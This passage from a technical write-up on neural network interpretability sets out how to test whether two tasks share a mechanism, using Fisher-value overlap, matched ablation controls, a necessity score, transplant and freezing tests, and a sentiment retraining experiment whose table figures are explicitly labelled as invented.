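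These results support overlap scores. The coarse circuits overlapped heavily, and removing either one had nearly the same effect, while the neuron circuits overlapped little and removing them did specific damage. But the method used to find a circuit affected which components it contained more than the task did. Two methods that searched for whole components on the same task found circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks found circuits with an index of 0.56. Neither method uses Fisher values, though both rely on a gradient-like signal, and Fisher values and ablation scores might disagree just as much.

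### Judging a claim that two tasks share a mechanism

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking a claim that tasks A and B share a mechanism because their Fisher overlap is high.

1. Compare the overlap with its chance level, with the overlap between A and an unrelated task C in the same format, and with the split-half ceiling.
2. Remove the weights that have high Fisher values on both A and B, and measure A, B and C. Then do the same with the weights that matter only to A and with those that matter only to B.
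3. Remove equally many other weights, several times over, and measure the same three tasks.
4. Transplant or retrain the shared weights and check whether both tasks change as the shared mechanism predicts.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives a formula that combines the ablation with its control:

necessity = (accuracy after removing the control set − accuracy after removing the shared set) / normal accuracy

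The following numbers are invented to show what a convincing result would look like.

| Weights removed | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shared by A and B | 30% | 34% | 72% |
| Same number at random | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| Important for A only | 45% | 70% | 73% |

The necessity of the shared weights is 0.55 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.01 for C. If the score on C had also fallen to about 30%, the shared weights would be general-purpose, like the twelve dimensions that support long answers. If the score on A had fallen and the score on B had not, B would be sensitive to the shared weights without depending on them.

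The random sets should come from the same layers and the same kinds of weight as the shared set, and ideally have activations of similar size. Weights with high Fisher values tend to be associated with large activations, and removing any such weights may break a network. It is also safer to replace a component's activation with its average than with zero. Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zeros can fall outside a network's normal range, so that removing even an unimportant component causes damage.

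Ablation can miss a mechanism that has backups. It can also make tasks appear to share a mechanism when they don't, as in the four-weight layer, where both tasks depend on every weight but use separate directions. When computing the full Fisher matrix is feasible, removing the directions that matter to both tasks is a better test than removing individual weights.

In a transplant experiment, researchers copy only the shared weights from a network fine-tuned on A into the pretrained network and measure performance on B. They then repeat the test with equally many weights from outside the shared set. If only the shared weights improve performance on B, training on A has changed something that B uses. The freezing test shows whether protecting the shared weights prevents damage to B, with equally many random weights frozen as a control.

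Neither test rules out a shared answer format, because two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no" could gain from the same change to the output. Retraining the network on a new fact can distinguish a shared format from a shared computation. In the two review tasks described earlier, "yes" means positive for task A and negative for task B. An experimenter can train the network on A alone, using reviews in which an invented word appears only when the review is positive, and then add the word to reviews for task B.

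If both tasks use the same judgement of sentiment, the network should answer "no" to B more often when the word appears, even though training paired the word only with "yes". If training merely linked the word to the output "yes", the network should answer "yes" more often. If the tasks share neither the judgement nor this link, B's answers should not change. Repeating the training with only the shared weights free to change, and again with only an equal number of other weights free, would show whether the weights behind the high overlap are the ones used to judge sentiment.
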